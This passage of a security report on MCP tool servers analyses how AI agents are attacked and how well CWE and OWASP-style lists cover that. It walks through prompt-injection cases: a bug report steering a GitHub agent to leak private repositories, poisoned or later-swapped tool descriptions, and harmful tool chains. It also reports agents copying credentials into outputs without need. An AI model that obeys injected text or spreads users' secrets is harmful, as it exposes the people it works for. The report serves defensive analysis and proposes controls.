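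Such chains made up 8,422 of their reports (31%). They were able to reproduce 19 of the 20 chain reports in their 100-server sample, on nine of the servers. When they called only the last tool in each of those 19 chains, from the same starting state and with several kinds of input, the harm never occurred. A reviewer who tested those final tools one at a time would have passed them.

Three existing scanners, which examine tools separately, reported no chains on the same servers. Even a scanner that follows calls between functions would find no link here, because `write_file` never calls `execute_command`. The link appears only when a model or a person uses one after the other.

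The script example is also partly an old mistake, because a reviewer could object to the list of forbidden commands without considering `write_file`. Running commands in a sandbox would limit the damage from any script. Anna's three servers are a harder case because no single check is too weak.

Estimates of how common such flaws are depend heavily on the definition. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) reports 118 vulnerable data paths in 87 servers, about 0.6% of the 15,452 repositories searched. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) counts tools that could serve in an attack like the one on Anna, assuming that the attacker cannot compromise the host, the model or any server. It found 1,062 such tools among 12,230, on 370 of 1,360 servers. Many of them presumably work as intended, since a mail tool has to send mail, so this is a count of tools an attacker could use rather than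 of vulnerabilities.

### Secrets that spread without an attacker

In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested agents with no attacker present. They gave agents built on five models 147 tasks and eight servers, including ones for files, databases, a browser and a shell. They planted fake credentials in the data and checked whether an agent that read one later wrote it somewhere else.

Some tasks required the agent to copy credentials, because the instruction was to copy everything. Others asked for output such as a report or a script, where the model could have left the credentials out. In those tasks, agents copied a credential in 11.5% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 41.3% with MiniMax-M2.7, with the other three models in between.

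These figures measure how readily secrets spread, not whether they are disclosed to a stranger. The worst route by far ran from a web page to a local file or database. If Anna's assistant saves an administration page containing a key to her disk, nobody has stolen the key yet. But it is now in a file that nobody protects as a secret, and a later tool call could send that file out. Permissions on individual tools can't prevent this, because the assistant needs to read the page and write the file to do its task.

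### What the nearest CWE entries leave out

The GitHub agent is a confused deputy, and it meets the three conditions in CWE-441, MITRE's entry for that problem. The agent had access that the attacker lacked. The attacker could not send the request directly, because GitHub would not have shown a stranger the private repositories. And the attacker could get the agent to make a request that its owner never meant it to make on a stranger's behalf.

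The confused deputy here is the host with its model, because the GitHub server received a properly authenticated call from its user's client. CWE-441's remedy is to forward the original requester's identity, which would have let GitHub reject the call in step 4. But as with tool poisoning, the host has no reliable record of whose text led to the call.

MITRE's *CWE-250*, on unnecessary privileges, warns that designers of AI agents may use components with more privileges than the user intends. Its alternative name, "Excessive Agency", comes from OWASP and covers excessive functionality as well as excessive permissions. The entry fits the demonstration well because looking at a public project's issues doesn't require access to private repositories, and without that access the attack would have produced nothing.

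CWE-250 (Execution with Unnecessary Privileges) fits even less well when the task needs every permission the agent has. Suppose the owner asks the agent to answer public bug reports using a private plan for the next release. The agent must read strangers' text, read private data and publish a reply. All of these privileges are necessary, so a reviewer has nothing to report under CWE-250, even though the danger is the same as before.

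One CWE entry, MITRE's *Privilege Chaining* (CWE-268), covers two rights that together allow an unsafe action that neither would allow alone. This nearly fits the case here, but one of the three ingredients isn't a right in the usual sense. Reading a stranger's bug report gives the agent no new permission, only text that may change how it uses the permissions it has. The remedies in GCVE's *CWE-268*, such as managing trust zones explicitly, are sound but general.

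None of these entries specifies which tools and rights an agent may hold at the same time. A reviewer could test a host against a rule such as "a session that has read both private data and outside text may not publish anything without approval". MITRE's view of AI-related weaknesses, as first published, included CWE-250 but not CWE-441, which covers intermediaries, or CWE-268, which covers combinations of privileges, so someone who works only from that view would miss those two entries.

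### Do weaknesses that occur together form a chain?

Kumar and colleagues tried to find combinations with CWE itself. They sorted the 51 weaknesses from their scan into four groups: protocol (such as missing authorisation), tool (such as command injection), resource (such as path traversal) and prompt. Then they counted how often a project with weaknesses in one group also had some in another:

| Projects with weaknesses in this group | Share that also had weaknesses in this one |
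|---|---|
| Tool | Protocol, 87% |
| Resource | Protocol, 88% |
| Protocol | Resource, 79% |
| Prompt | Protocol, 94% |
| Prompt | Resource, 94% |
| Prompt | Tool, 78% |

They describe these pairs as exploit chains, in which weak access control lets attackers reach the other flaws. This can happen, but the overlap is weak evidence for it. Missing authorisation alone turned up in 154 of the 191 projects with any finding (81%), so a project picked at random from those 191 would have a protocol weakness at least 81% of the time, and 87% is barely higher.

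Kumar and colleagues also draw on the asymmetry in the table, where resource weaknesses predict protocol weaknesses better than the reverse. For any two groups A and B, though,

*share of A that has B ÷ share of B that has A = projects with B ÷ projects with A*

About 11% more projects have protocol weaknesses (88%) than resource weaknesses (79%), but this difference is not evidence that one enables the other.

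The prompt group's name is also misleading for this purpose, because the group includes log injection and cross-site scripting, and the study's threat model leaves out the effect of prompt injection on the client's model. Two findings in the same project may be in unrelated files with no path between them, and larger projects probably have more findings of every kind. Someone has to run a chain to show that it works, as Zha and colleagues did. A count within single projects also couldn't detect Anna's problem, which involves three separate servers.

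### Does the risk rise from 9% to 92%?

The most widely repeated figure on tool combinations comes from Pynt, which sells API security software. In July, Pynt (2025) announced that a single MCP server carries a 9% "exploitation risk", and its published figures put that risk at 92% for ten servers. VentureBeat reported the 92% figure as the probability of an exploit.

In *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, Yosef explains that Pynt checked 281 popular set-ups from public documentation and open-source agent frameworks for two properties. According to Pynt, 72% offered a sensitive capability, such as writing to disk or running code, and 13% accepted input that an attacker could control. About 9% had both and count as high-risk. *MCP Poses Security Risks*, a news summary, notes that Yosef didn't disclose how the estimates for larger sets were calculated.

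A simple model gives lower numbers. Suppose a user picks *n* servers at random, the two properties are independent, and a set is risky if it has each property somewhere. The chance of a risky set is then

*1 − 0.87ⁿ − 0.28ⁿ + (0.87 × 0.28)ⁿ*

The second term removes sets in which no server accepts outside input, and the third removes those with no sensitive capability. The last term adds back the sets with neither, which the formula has subtracted twice.

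| Servers | Pynt's figure | Simple model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 22% |
| 3 | 52% | 33% |
| 5 | 71% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 75% |

Changing the assumption of independence can't explain the gap for ten servers, because if 13% of servers accept outside input, about a quarter of random sets of ten will contain none that do. Pynt must have assumed something else. Its figures for three, five and ten servers happen to fit a constant 22% chance per server, but that contradicts its own 9% figure for a single server.

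Users don't pick servers at random either. Someone who connects a mail server probably also wants a calendar and files, which could make dangerous combinations more common than the simple model suggests. Neither column is the probability of an attack, because both leave out whether anyone targets the user, whether the model complies and whether the host prompts for approval. The 92% therefore should not go into a risk assessment. Pynt did demonstrate real attacks, though, including a crafted email that led to code execution through a second server. The general point also holds, because adding a server can't remove a dangerous combination that is already there.

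### Controls on the combination

Limiting an agent's permissions is the most dependable control when the task allows it. MITRE recommends isolated accounts that are each used for a single task. For the GitHub agent, that means a token limited to the public repository when it only needs to read public issues. Invariant Labs objects that fixed token permissions are too rigid for agents. Such permissions are inconvenient, but here they would have stopped the leak whatever the model did.

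When a task needs both private data and strangers' text, the work can sometimes be split between two sessions. The first reads the public issues and has no private access. It passes only an issue number and a category from a fixed list to the second, which has access to the private plan and does the rest. The format is restricted because a free-text summary could carry the attacker's request into the second session. Much useful work doesn't fit into a fixed list, so this isn't a general solution.

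Tracking where data came from makes further checks possible. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, proposes marking data that a sensitive tool has read and blocking it from tools that send to the network, unless the user consents. Li and colleagues tested a guard of this general kind on the MCPHunt tasks that move data from a web page to local storage. The share of unsafe runs fell from 79.5% to 51.3%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without the guard. This was a pilot with one model and 39 pairs of runs, and a credential still got through in half of the guarded runs.

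Information that isn't a fixed string is harder to track. MCPHunt scores a leak by looking for an exact copy of the credential, which would miss a paraphrase of someone's plan to move to South America. A host could instead treat everything the model writes after reading a private note as private. That would catch the paraphrase, but Anna would need to approve every email for the rest of the session.

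Instructions in the prompt can reduce accidental spread. Detailed rules and examples cut the share of runs in which GPT-5.4 copied unnecessary credentials from 13.9% to 0.3%. MiniMax-M2.7 improved much less, and a brief privacy reminder had little effect on any of the three models tested. These tests didn't include an attacker, so they don't show how well such rules work against text written to override them.

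The remaining option is to ask the user before each tool call. Claude Desktop does this by default, which could have stopped the GitHub attack. Invariant Labs writes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* presents this as the researchers' suspicion, and neither source gives data on how common it is. It is still very plausible, because nearly every request a user sees will be harmless. Pynt's advice to confirm every server call would make this habit worse.

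Asking the user to confirm each call separately also hides the leak, because "read this file" and "open a pull request" both look reasonable. *MCP-38* suggests asking the user to approve the whole chain when it would send data out. In the GitHub case, a single question showing the pull request's text and public destination would have given the owner a fair chance of noticing the salary. To ask only when a chain would send data out, the host must have tracked the data.

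### Isn't this just threat modelling?

A security specialist might reply that none of this is new, because threat modelling has long covered combinations of harmless parts. Threat modelling means drawing a system's data flows and asking what an attacker could do at each point. CWE-250 lists threat modelling among the ways to detect unnecessary privileges, and MITRE adds that such manual methods may work better than strictly automated ones, especially for design problems. A diagram of the GitHub set-up would have shown data flowing to the agent from both public issues and private repositories, and from the agent back to a public page.

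This reply is largely right, and it is a good argument against treating CWE or any other list of weaknesses as a complete review. But agents make the drawing less informative, because a model can pass any tool's output to any other tool unless the host prevents it. With ten tools, the reviewer has to consider 90 ordered pairs.

Someone also has to make the drawing. The developers of the notes, mail and browser servers can't, because they don't know which other servers Anna uses. In a company, an administrator who approves servers for staff could do it. At home, Anna has to do it herself, though she was only asked whether she wanted to connect each of the three servers.

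## How long does a passed check stay valid?

Anna answered that question on the day she connected each server. A company's review is usually far more thorough, but it also covers only one version of a server at one time. Afterwards, the server's author can rewrite its tool descriptions, the packages it depends on can change, and the host can switch to another model. Some servers go into use without any review.

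### Definitions that change after approval

Suppose the weather server's description was harmless when Anna approved it, and its author added the sentence about her settings file a month later. Her client requests the tool list as usual, receives the new text and passes it to the model. Replacing a harmless definition after it has been approved is called a "rug pull". Even a careful review of the original description would have found nothing wrong.

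MCP does little to expose the switch. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the protocol has no versions or hashes (short fingerprints computed from a text that change when the text changes) for tool definitions, and clients don't keep a snapshot of what the user approved. *ChainWatch* (2026) adds that MCP doesn't require anyone to log tool calls, so an investigator may not be able to tell what happened after the change.

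A server can notify clients when its tool list changes, but a malicious server can skip the notification. Padilla's scanner looked for unannounced changes by requesting the list twice, either 30 seconds apart or with a tool call in between. It compared names and input schemas, so it could miss a rewritten description. It would also miss a change made a month later.

The official MCP registry doesn't show how often tool definitions change, because none of its 72,606 version records contains them. Kraishan instead compared what the registry does store, such as package names, server addresses and a short description. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed at least one of these. That is about 21% of all 21,643 servers, but servers with a single version have no earlier record to compare. In 370 cases, the server's remote address moved to a different host while its name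 stayed the same. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations, but an installed client gets no warning of a move, whether routine or hostile.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days. On a typical day, about 1.5% of entries changed. If every change affected a different server, the share changed after 30 days would be

*1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 36%*

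The measured share was only 11.9%, because the same servers kept changing. The most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of all changes. But Bharti found that rechecking the 5% with the most past changes would catch only about a fifth of the description changes among servers already seen. Comparing every description's hash works better. Only 3.3% of descriptions changed within 30 days. However, these are registry summaries of at most 100 characters, and the descriptions that a model reads may change more or less often.

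### Pinned servers with moving dependencies

Administrators often "pin" a server by naming one exact version in the host's configuration, to prevent automatic updates. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that this failed in tests at the lab of Corelight, a network security company. Over five weeks, a server pinned to one release ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, although nobody had changed its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library, a library for login tokens and the MCP developer kit.

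The AI assistants on that workstation started their servers with uvx, a program that downloads a Python package and runs it. The pin kept the server's own code from changing. For one community server, though, uvx ignored the project's lock file, which recorded the packages with their hashes. It used the package's declared dependencies instead, and these can allow a range of versions. Whenever uvx rebuilt the environment, it chose about 60 packages again from the public Python index.

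Most launches reused a stored environment, but uvx still had 19 builds of the same release in its cache, about one for every two days. A hijacked package may be online for only a few hours, so frequent rebuilding gives a server more chances to install one. Zorz doesn't report that any of the changed packages was malicious, and some of the updates may have fixed security flaws. But Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* describes an attack that compromised indirect dependencies of the official TypeScript kit, so any server built with that kit was potentially exposed.

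Corelight also reviewed 35 servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or at each installation or image build. Fetching at every launch creates considerably more exposure, because a server that fetches packages only when someone reinstalls it will change much less often.

Freezing the whole environment did work. Corelight pinned five servers to a commit (an exact revision of the source code), installed each one once from a lock file with hashes, launched it directly and turned off update checks. Over two weeks and 457 starts, the installed packages always matched the original list. But frozen packages age, so someone has to keep checking the server for newly discovered vulnerabilities. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages, some of them security-sensitive,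 were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day.

### The mail server that turned malicious

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that an npm package called postmark-mcp was stealing its users' messages, and called it the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The publisher had copied code from a public project by Postmark, a service companies use to send email, and released it under the same name. Fifteen versions worked as advertised before version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the publisher controlled. Postmark confirmed that it had nothing to do with the package.

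A reviewer would have been right to pass an earlier version. Pinning that version would have kept the extra line out until someone moved the pin. Bishop Fox, another security company, advises reviewing a package again before doing so, and a reviewer who compared the two releases would have had a good chance of noticing the new recipient. Comparing tool definitions would not have helped because, according to Koi, nothing else in the release changed. When the model called the mail tool, the result showed that the email had been sent.

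The publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted them, but copies already installed kept sending the emails. Koi advised users to uninstall it and replace any credentials they had sent by email.

Koi's estimate of the damage is much less certain. Koi assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads represented active users, and so estimated that 300 organisations were affected and 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports just over 1,643 total downloads before removal and dates the malicious version to 17 September. Some of those downloads were presumably harmless versions, so 300 may well be too high.

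### What 193 missing servers show

A reviewed server can also disappear. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July 2026, 193 (41.6%) no longer answered as MCP servers on 24 July. Padilla takes this as evidence of rapid deployment without security review.

The figure shows that a web address is a poor way to identify a reviewed server. The same vulnerable code can reappear at another address with no link to the earlier report. The figure is much weaker evidence of how well servers are maintained. Padilla's list of likely causes includes preview deployments, restarts on hosting platforms and laptops going offline, none of which implies neglect. A server whose operator added a login during those three days could also have counted as missing, because the scan confirmed only servers that completed the handshake. Padilla ran no later scan to check how many servers came back.

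Only nine (22%) of the 41 servers rated critical had gone offline. Critical servers were more likely than the rest to stay online, at least over these three days. The scan covered only public servers, so it can't show how long people keep using local ones.

### Changed code, changed text and a changed model

CWE and the generic lists deal best with changed code. MITRE's *CWE-494* covers products that download and run code without sufficiently verifying its origin and integrity. The entry fits Corelight's community server reasonably well, because uvx skipped the lock file whose hashes would have exposed a substituted package. It fits postmark-mcp less well. An origin check could have shown that Postmark wasn't the publisher, but an integrity check would have passed because users received exactly what the publisher had released.

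CWE-829 (functionality from an untrusted source) describes the mistake of a company that installed the impostor. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) classifies the package under CWE-506, embedded malicious code, which describes the package itself most directly. Snyk lists no CVE number for it. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) records it under an identifier for malicious packages, so a company that checks its software only against CVE records could miss it.

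CWE-1395 covers dependence on a third-party component with known vulnerabilities. It applies to a frozen server once somebody finds a flaw in one of its packages. Automatic updates reduce that problem but make it easier for a hijacked package to reach the server, so a reviewer has to check for both problems.

The generic lists have similar coverage. OWASP's Top 10 includes supply chain failures and integrity failures, and MITRE places CWE-494 in the integrity category. A reviewer who follows these lists would ask for a component inventory, verified hashes and an update process. For a local server, those measures often protect the tool descriptions too, because the descriptions are usually part of the pinned code.

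They don't protect the descriptions of a remote server. Anna's client never downloads the weather server's code, so CWE-494 doesn't apply. The operator can change both the code and the descriptions at any time. MITRE notes only that software delivered as a service "might introduce additional subtleties".

| What changes after the review | Closest CWE entry | Useful control |
|---|---|---|
| A new release contains hostile code | CWE-506 or CWE-829 | Pin the version and review the differences before updating |
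| A launcher fetches different dependencies | CWE-494, if it skips the integrity check | Install from a lock file with hashes |
| Someone finds a flaw in a frozen package | CWE-1395 | Scan regularly and update |
| A remote server rewrites a tool description | None that fits well | Compare hashes and ask for approval again |
| The host switches to another model | None | Repeat the tests with the new model |

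The last row involves no change to the server, so every version number and hash there stays the same. Models differed widely in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, so switching models could make Anna's assistant far more or far less likely to obey a hostile description. A new model may also read an honest but vague description differently, for example by calling `delete_note` when Anna asks it to clear a draft.

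### Keeping an approval current

For local servers, the main remedy is a complete lock file and a launch command that uses it, which worked for Corelight. *MCP-SUPPLY-01*, a community requirement in the MCP Server Security Standard, includes a test in which the reviewer alters one hash in the lock file, which should make the installation fail. The test is most useful with the command that users run, because if that command skips the lock file, the installation would succeed and reveal the problem.

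Docker ties each local server in its MCP registry to a specific Git commit, because a branch name or the label "latest" can point to different code the next day. Some of Corelight's configurations also named an exact commit, but that doesn't pin the dependencies if the installer chooses them again at each install.

To protect tool definitions, ReversingLabs recommends hashing the descriptions and schemas at the time of approval. A client could do it like this:

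1. When Anna approves a server, the client saves each tool's definition and its hash.
2. Each time the client receives the tool list, it computes the hashes again.
3. If a hash has changed, the client withholds that tool from the model and shows Anna the old and new text.
4. The model can use the tool again once she approves the new definition.

Kraishan proposes the same treatment for a server that moves to a different host. Signed definitions, which some researchers have proposed, can't replace renewed approval, because a signature shows only who published the text. If harmless edits are frequent, Anna may start approving them without reading, so the client should highlight the words that changed.

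Hashing a tool's definition doesn't detect changes in its behavior if the definition stays the same. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *ProbeID* recording a tool's responses to test inputs at approval and replaying those inputs later to check for changes. They did this for 59 tools on 16 real servers over eleven weeks, and seven tools' responses changed despite pinned versions. Three weather tools returned new content, and the responses of a tool that recommends Amazon documentation differed by the maximum possible amount on the study's measure. The other three gave different error messages after a reinstallation because their developer kit accepted two major versions of a validation library. The researchers found no evidence of malice.

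In a separate experiment, an agent used altered versions of its tools. It received wrong values in 15 of 16 tasks without the check and in nine with the check. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test inputs never triggered the altered behaviour. The check also can't detect a side effect that leaves the response unchanged, so postmark-mcp would probably have passed. The mail service's log would have been a better place to look because it could show the extra recipient.

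When the model changes, the host's operator has to rerun the injection tests, several times each, along with a sample of ordinary tasks. Some providers let customers fix the model version, which lets the operator decide when to switch. If a provider can replace the model without changing its name, the operator may not know that a new test is due. Chen and colleagues cite work on detecting such replacements from a model's responses.

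None of this protects a company from servers it doesn't know about. Koi writes that developers adopt MCP servers on their own, so the servers appear in no inventory and skip the usual vendor checks. Koi sells software that addresses this problem and gives no count, but the claim is plausible because adding a local server can take as little as one line in a configuration file. An administrator can search those files on staff computers and compare the results with the list of approved servers.

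The inventory should record each server's name, exact version, lock file, definition hashes and credentials, along with the model used in testing. A company that hears about a hijacked package can then find out which servers contain it and which passwords to replace.

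## Do agent-specific lists close the gaps?

Lists written for AI agents name most of the failures that generic lists leave out, such as poisoned tool descriptions and harmful combinations of tools that are safe on their own. But only a few of their entries include something a reviewer can test, and passing a test for prompt injection may prove little.

### The main lists and their status

The OWASP MCP Top 10 is the list closest in subject to agent tool servers. It is still in beta while OWASP collects feedback on its usability and coverage. Its ten risks include exposed secrets, tool poisoning, command injection, missing audit records and unapproved servers.

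The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers AI agents whether or not they use MCP. OWASP released it in December 2025 with input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies (OWASP, 2025). Each risk has a code starting with ASI. The first, ASI01, is agent goal hijack, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as malicious content that changes an agent's objectives or decisions.

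Both are lists of risks, whereas OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* lists requirements and is modelled on the ASVS for ordinary applications. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, including one on agents and one on MCP. OWASP's (2026) listing for a June conference talk described more than 400 requirements in 14 chapters, so the standard must have shrunk before its release. It has three levels of rigour, and OWASP recommends at least the second for most systems in production.

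*MCP-38*, by Shen, Toyoda and Leung, reached version 1.0 in March 2026. They considered what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust in each part of the protocol, and kept only threats that someone had carried out in a laboratory or in practice. They sorted the remaining 38 into five groups, so that threats in the same group need similar countermeasures.

The US National Security Agency followed in May with *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), which describes security concerns and real cases. Its nine recommendations include sandboxing tools, logging every call and scanning the network for unapproved servers. The document predates the protocol's July revision, so its advice on protecting sessions no longer fits the newest servers.

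The MCP project's security guidance is narrower and more precise. It sets rules against specific mistakes, such as forwarding a user's token to another service, and a reviewer can test many of these rules directly. But the project also warns that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", a passage the NSA quotes.

OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) announced another list in January.

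### What they name and what a reviewer can test

The last column of the table is based mainly on Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, which summarises the released standard's requirements for agents and MCP servers. Items marked "draft" come from a draft of the MCP chapter and may have changed before release. "Not by name" means that a list has no entry for the failure, although a broader entry might cover it.

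| Failure | OWASP MCP Top 10 | Agentic Top 10 | NSA | MCP-38 | Related AISVS requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing authorisation | MCP07 | ASI03, broadly | Named | MCP-05, in part | Check the caller's rights to each tool |
| Command injection | MCP05 | ASI05 | Named | MCP-07 | Validate input against the schema |
| Path traversal and SSRF | Not by name | Not by name | Not by name | MCP-08 and MCP-09 | Validate input against the schema |
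| Exposed secrets | MCP01 | ASI03, in part | Tokens only | MCP-02 | Get separate tokens for outside services (draft) |
| Poisoned tool description | MCP03 | ASI04, broadly | Named | MCP-10 and MCP-11 | Connect only to approved servers |
| Instructions in a tool's result | MCP03 and MCP06 | ASI01 | Named | MCP-12 and MCP-20 | Screen results before the model reads them |
| Definition changed after approval | Not by name | Not by name | Named | MCP-16 | Ask for approval again (draft) |
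| Harmful combination of tools | Not by name | ASI02, in part | Named | MCP-17 | Get human approval for high-impact actions |
| Unapproved server | MCP09 | Not by name | Named | MCP-18 | Connect only to approved servers |
| Change of model | Not by name | Not by name | Not by name | Not by name | A chapter on managing model changes |

The row for path traversal and SSRF is the most worrying for anyone planning to replace a generic checklist with a newer one. Path traversal is among the most common flaws in tool servers, yet it has no entry in either OWASP Top 10 for agents. A team that used only the MCP Top 10 could test `export_note` for command injection and never test whether `read_note` can return a file outside the notes folder. AISVS helps only partly, because a hostile path can match the schema, as it did in `read_note`.

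The draft requires the user's token to authorise both the tool and the specific values in the call. That would stop Ben from opening Anna's note 42, but it would not stop a web page from leading Anna's assistant to delete her own note 41, because Anna is allowed to delete it.

Screening tool results for hidden instructions is harder to verify. A reviewer can easily confirm that a screen exists, but not that it works. A screen that misses as many attacks as the description scanner Shaikh and Montaruli tested could still meet the requirement. The requirement would be more useful if it specified a set of attacks, a number of runs and a maximum attack success rate. Someone would then have to repeat the test whenever the model changed. The NSA recommends, among other checks, scanning outputs for forbidden keywords, a kind of filter that David C considers unreliable.

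Its advice on combining tools is better. The NSA suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, so that tools for public data stay apart from tools for health or financial records. A reviewer can check whether any session has access to tools from both groups. Anna's assistant would fail this test, because it can reach her notes and a stranger's web page in the same session.

The NSA is less accurate about the GitHub case. It blames a lack of fine-grained permissions, which it says "enabled malicious or compromised tools" to copy private content into public repositories. Broad access was part of the problem, but no tool in that demonstration was malicious or compromised. The instructions came from a bug report, so a reviewer looking for a bad tool would have found none.

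### Weaknesses, attacks and management failings in one list

The OWASP MCP Top 10 mixes programming mistakes (such as command injection), attacks (such as tool poisoning) and management failings (such as a missing audit trail and unapproved servers). An organisation can have both of these management failings even if its software has no bugs.

Incidents are hard to count because one incident can fit several categories. In a demonstration that the NSA describes, researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation and replaced it after its second use. The new description led the agent to hand over the user's WhatsApp messages. If this happened at a company, it would count as tool poisoning (MCP03). If nobody had approved the malicious server, it would also count as a shadow server (MCP09), and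 if nobody had logged the calls, as a lack of audit (MCP08). All three labels would be correct, so two people counting incidents by category could get different totals from the same cases.

A list that mixes different kinds of problems can still raise awareness, which is the purpose of an OWASP Top 10. OWASP's web list also puts logging failures next to injection, and few people object. The mixture matters when researchers use the categories for statistics or when a developer needs to know what to repair.

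Some entries also overlap. OWASP includes compromised tool outputs in its description of tool poisoning, so a hostile instruction in a tool's result fits both MCP03 (tool poisoning) and MCP06 (prompt injection). A password that stays in the model's memory fits both MCP01 (secret exposure) and MCP10 (over-sharing of context). MCP01 suggests revoking and replacing the password, while MCP10 suggests keeping users' contexts separate, and the owner should probably do both.

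The wording isn't settled either. MCP06 is now "Prompt Injection via Contextual Payloads", but a summary of OWASP's beta version 0.1 has "intent subversion" in its place. Gorgiev and Sutton, who work for the security testing company Equixly, call it "intent flow subversion" in *Mapping NSA's MCP guidance to the OWASP MCP Top 10*. Their table matches each of the NSA's recommendations to OWASP entries but leaves MCP06, MCP07 and MCP10 unmatched. Another reviewer could easily have matched two of these, because the NSA recommends checking tool outputs for injected prompts, which fits MCP06, and scanning for servers that need no login, which fits MCP07.

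Gorgiev and Sutton also propose a test for each OWASP entry, and these tests are more useful than the mapping. For exposed tokens, a tester replays a recorded session with an expired token and confirms that the server refuses it. For over-sharing, the tester runs two users' tasks through the same client and checks whether information from one task appears in the other.

Greater detail hasn't made *MCP-38* consistent. Shen and colleagues map their threats to the two finished OWASP lists, and some of the results are odd:

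- They map instructions hidden in a tool's main description to supply chain risks, but instructions hidden in the description of one of its arguments to memory and context poisoning.
- They map SSRF to prompt injection, among other categories, although an attacker can exploit it without a model.
- They write that three threats, including changed definitions and DNS rebinding, have no OWASP counterpart, but their own table gives all three at least one.

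Shen and colleagues also compared five security products with their list and concluded that the products together cover at most 18 of the 38 threats. However, their lists for the individual products contain only ten distinct threats. Either way, most of the 38 are uncovered. The comparison shows what the products are designed to detect but does not measure how often they succeed.

### Three meanings of MCP01

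Padilla's scan of public servers used a different list, the MCP Security Top 10. Padilla notes that it is independent of OWASP, but it reuses OWASP's style of code. *MCP-38* has similar codes with a hyphen:

| Number | OWASP MCP Top 10 | Padilla's list | MCP-38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | Secret exposure | Tool poisoning | Identity spoofing |
| 05 | Command injection | Schema bypass | Excessive permissions |
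| 07 | Missing authentication and authorisation | Sensitive data exposure | Command injection |
| 10 | Over-sharing of context | Supply chain | Poisoned tool description |

If an auditor reports "MCP07" without naming the list, a developer might look for a missing login, a leaked token or an unsafe shell command, depending on which list they check. Someone summarizing Padilla's results could also misreport the 47 servers flagged under MCP01 as 47 servers with exposed secrets.

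Including the list and its version in every reference solves this problem. For AISVS, OWASP recommends references such as `v1.0-C9.4.3`, because requirement numbers can change between releases. CWE numbers are much safer to cite, since CWE-78 has the same meaning in every tool and report.

### Does AI need a classification of its own?

The competing lists reflect a disagreement about whether agent failures are new. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, written for the US cybersecurity agency CISA in 2023, Lai and Spring wrote that "AI is a type of software system" and should meet the same expectations as other software. Spring and Bawa's *AI Red Teaming* likewise treats staged attacks on AI systems as part of established software testing and evaluation.

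Similarly, most entries in the AI view of MITRE's catalogue belong to the group that MITRE's *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML* describes as common in products without AI. Because this counts catalogue entries rather than reported flaws, it is weaker evidence than the work of He and colleagues, who traced most of the MCP vulnerabilities they studied to insufficient input validation.

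Shen and colleagues argue the opposite in *MCP-38*. An attacker who controls any text the model reads can steer the agent without touching its code, and they see this as an attack with "no direct equivalent in classical software security". They cite the GitHub leak and the flaw in mcp-remote, and write that no single entry in any existing framework adequately describes either one. This is persuasive for the GitHub leak. But mcp-remote passed a hostile address to a command shell, which is ordinary OS command injection (CWE-78). CWE was not among the four frameworks they reviewed.

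The NSA agrees with both sides. It classifies the execution of attackers' code under four CWE entries that predate MCP, but it also warns of "novel and systemic risks" from agents that choose tools at run time, trust one another's output and share context between tasks. These positions are compatible because the same server can have familiar bugs and new risks.

Vulnerability identifiers are also disputed. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, systems for sharing vulnerability information assume that a patch or configuration change can fix the flaw, which doesn't hold for attacks such as model poisoning. The worry is that a failure without an identifier goes uncounted and nobody has to repair it. The rejection of all of Shaikh and Montaruli's reports supports that worry.

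NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should be left out of the CVE register because their failures look like vulnerabilities but don't meet the register's definition of one. StackAware's *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* objects to a CISA proposal to track model flaws in a similar register, arguing that models don't behave the same way every time and that CVE records already produce too much noise.

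Prompt injection can get a CVE number when a particular product has something to fix, as the records for MoviePilot and Amazon's agent tools show. Failures with no obvious product to blame, such as a leak through three servers that have no flaws of their own, are the most likely to go uncounted. A new list of risks wouldn't change that, because it would only name types of problem, such as "tool poisoning". Counting requires a record of each case and an organisation willing to accept that record.

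Extending CWE is a possible compromise. Cisco describes a CWE working group that reviews proposed AI entries. A CWE entry for unsafe combinations of tool permissions would be useful even without other changes to the catalogue.

### What evidence would settle the dispute?

In a fair test, reviewers would independently label the same incidents, with one group using CWE alone and another using an agent-specific list. The new categories would be justified if reviewers in the second group agreed with each other more often and also chose repairs that stopped the attacks.

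Raw agreement isn't enough, because reviewers who use one label for nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

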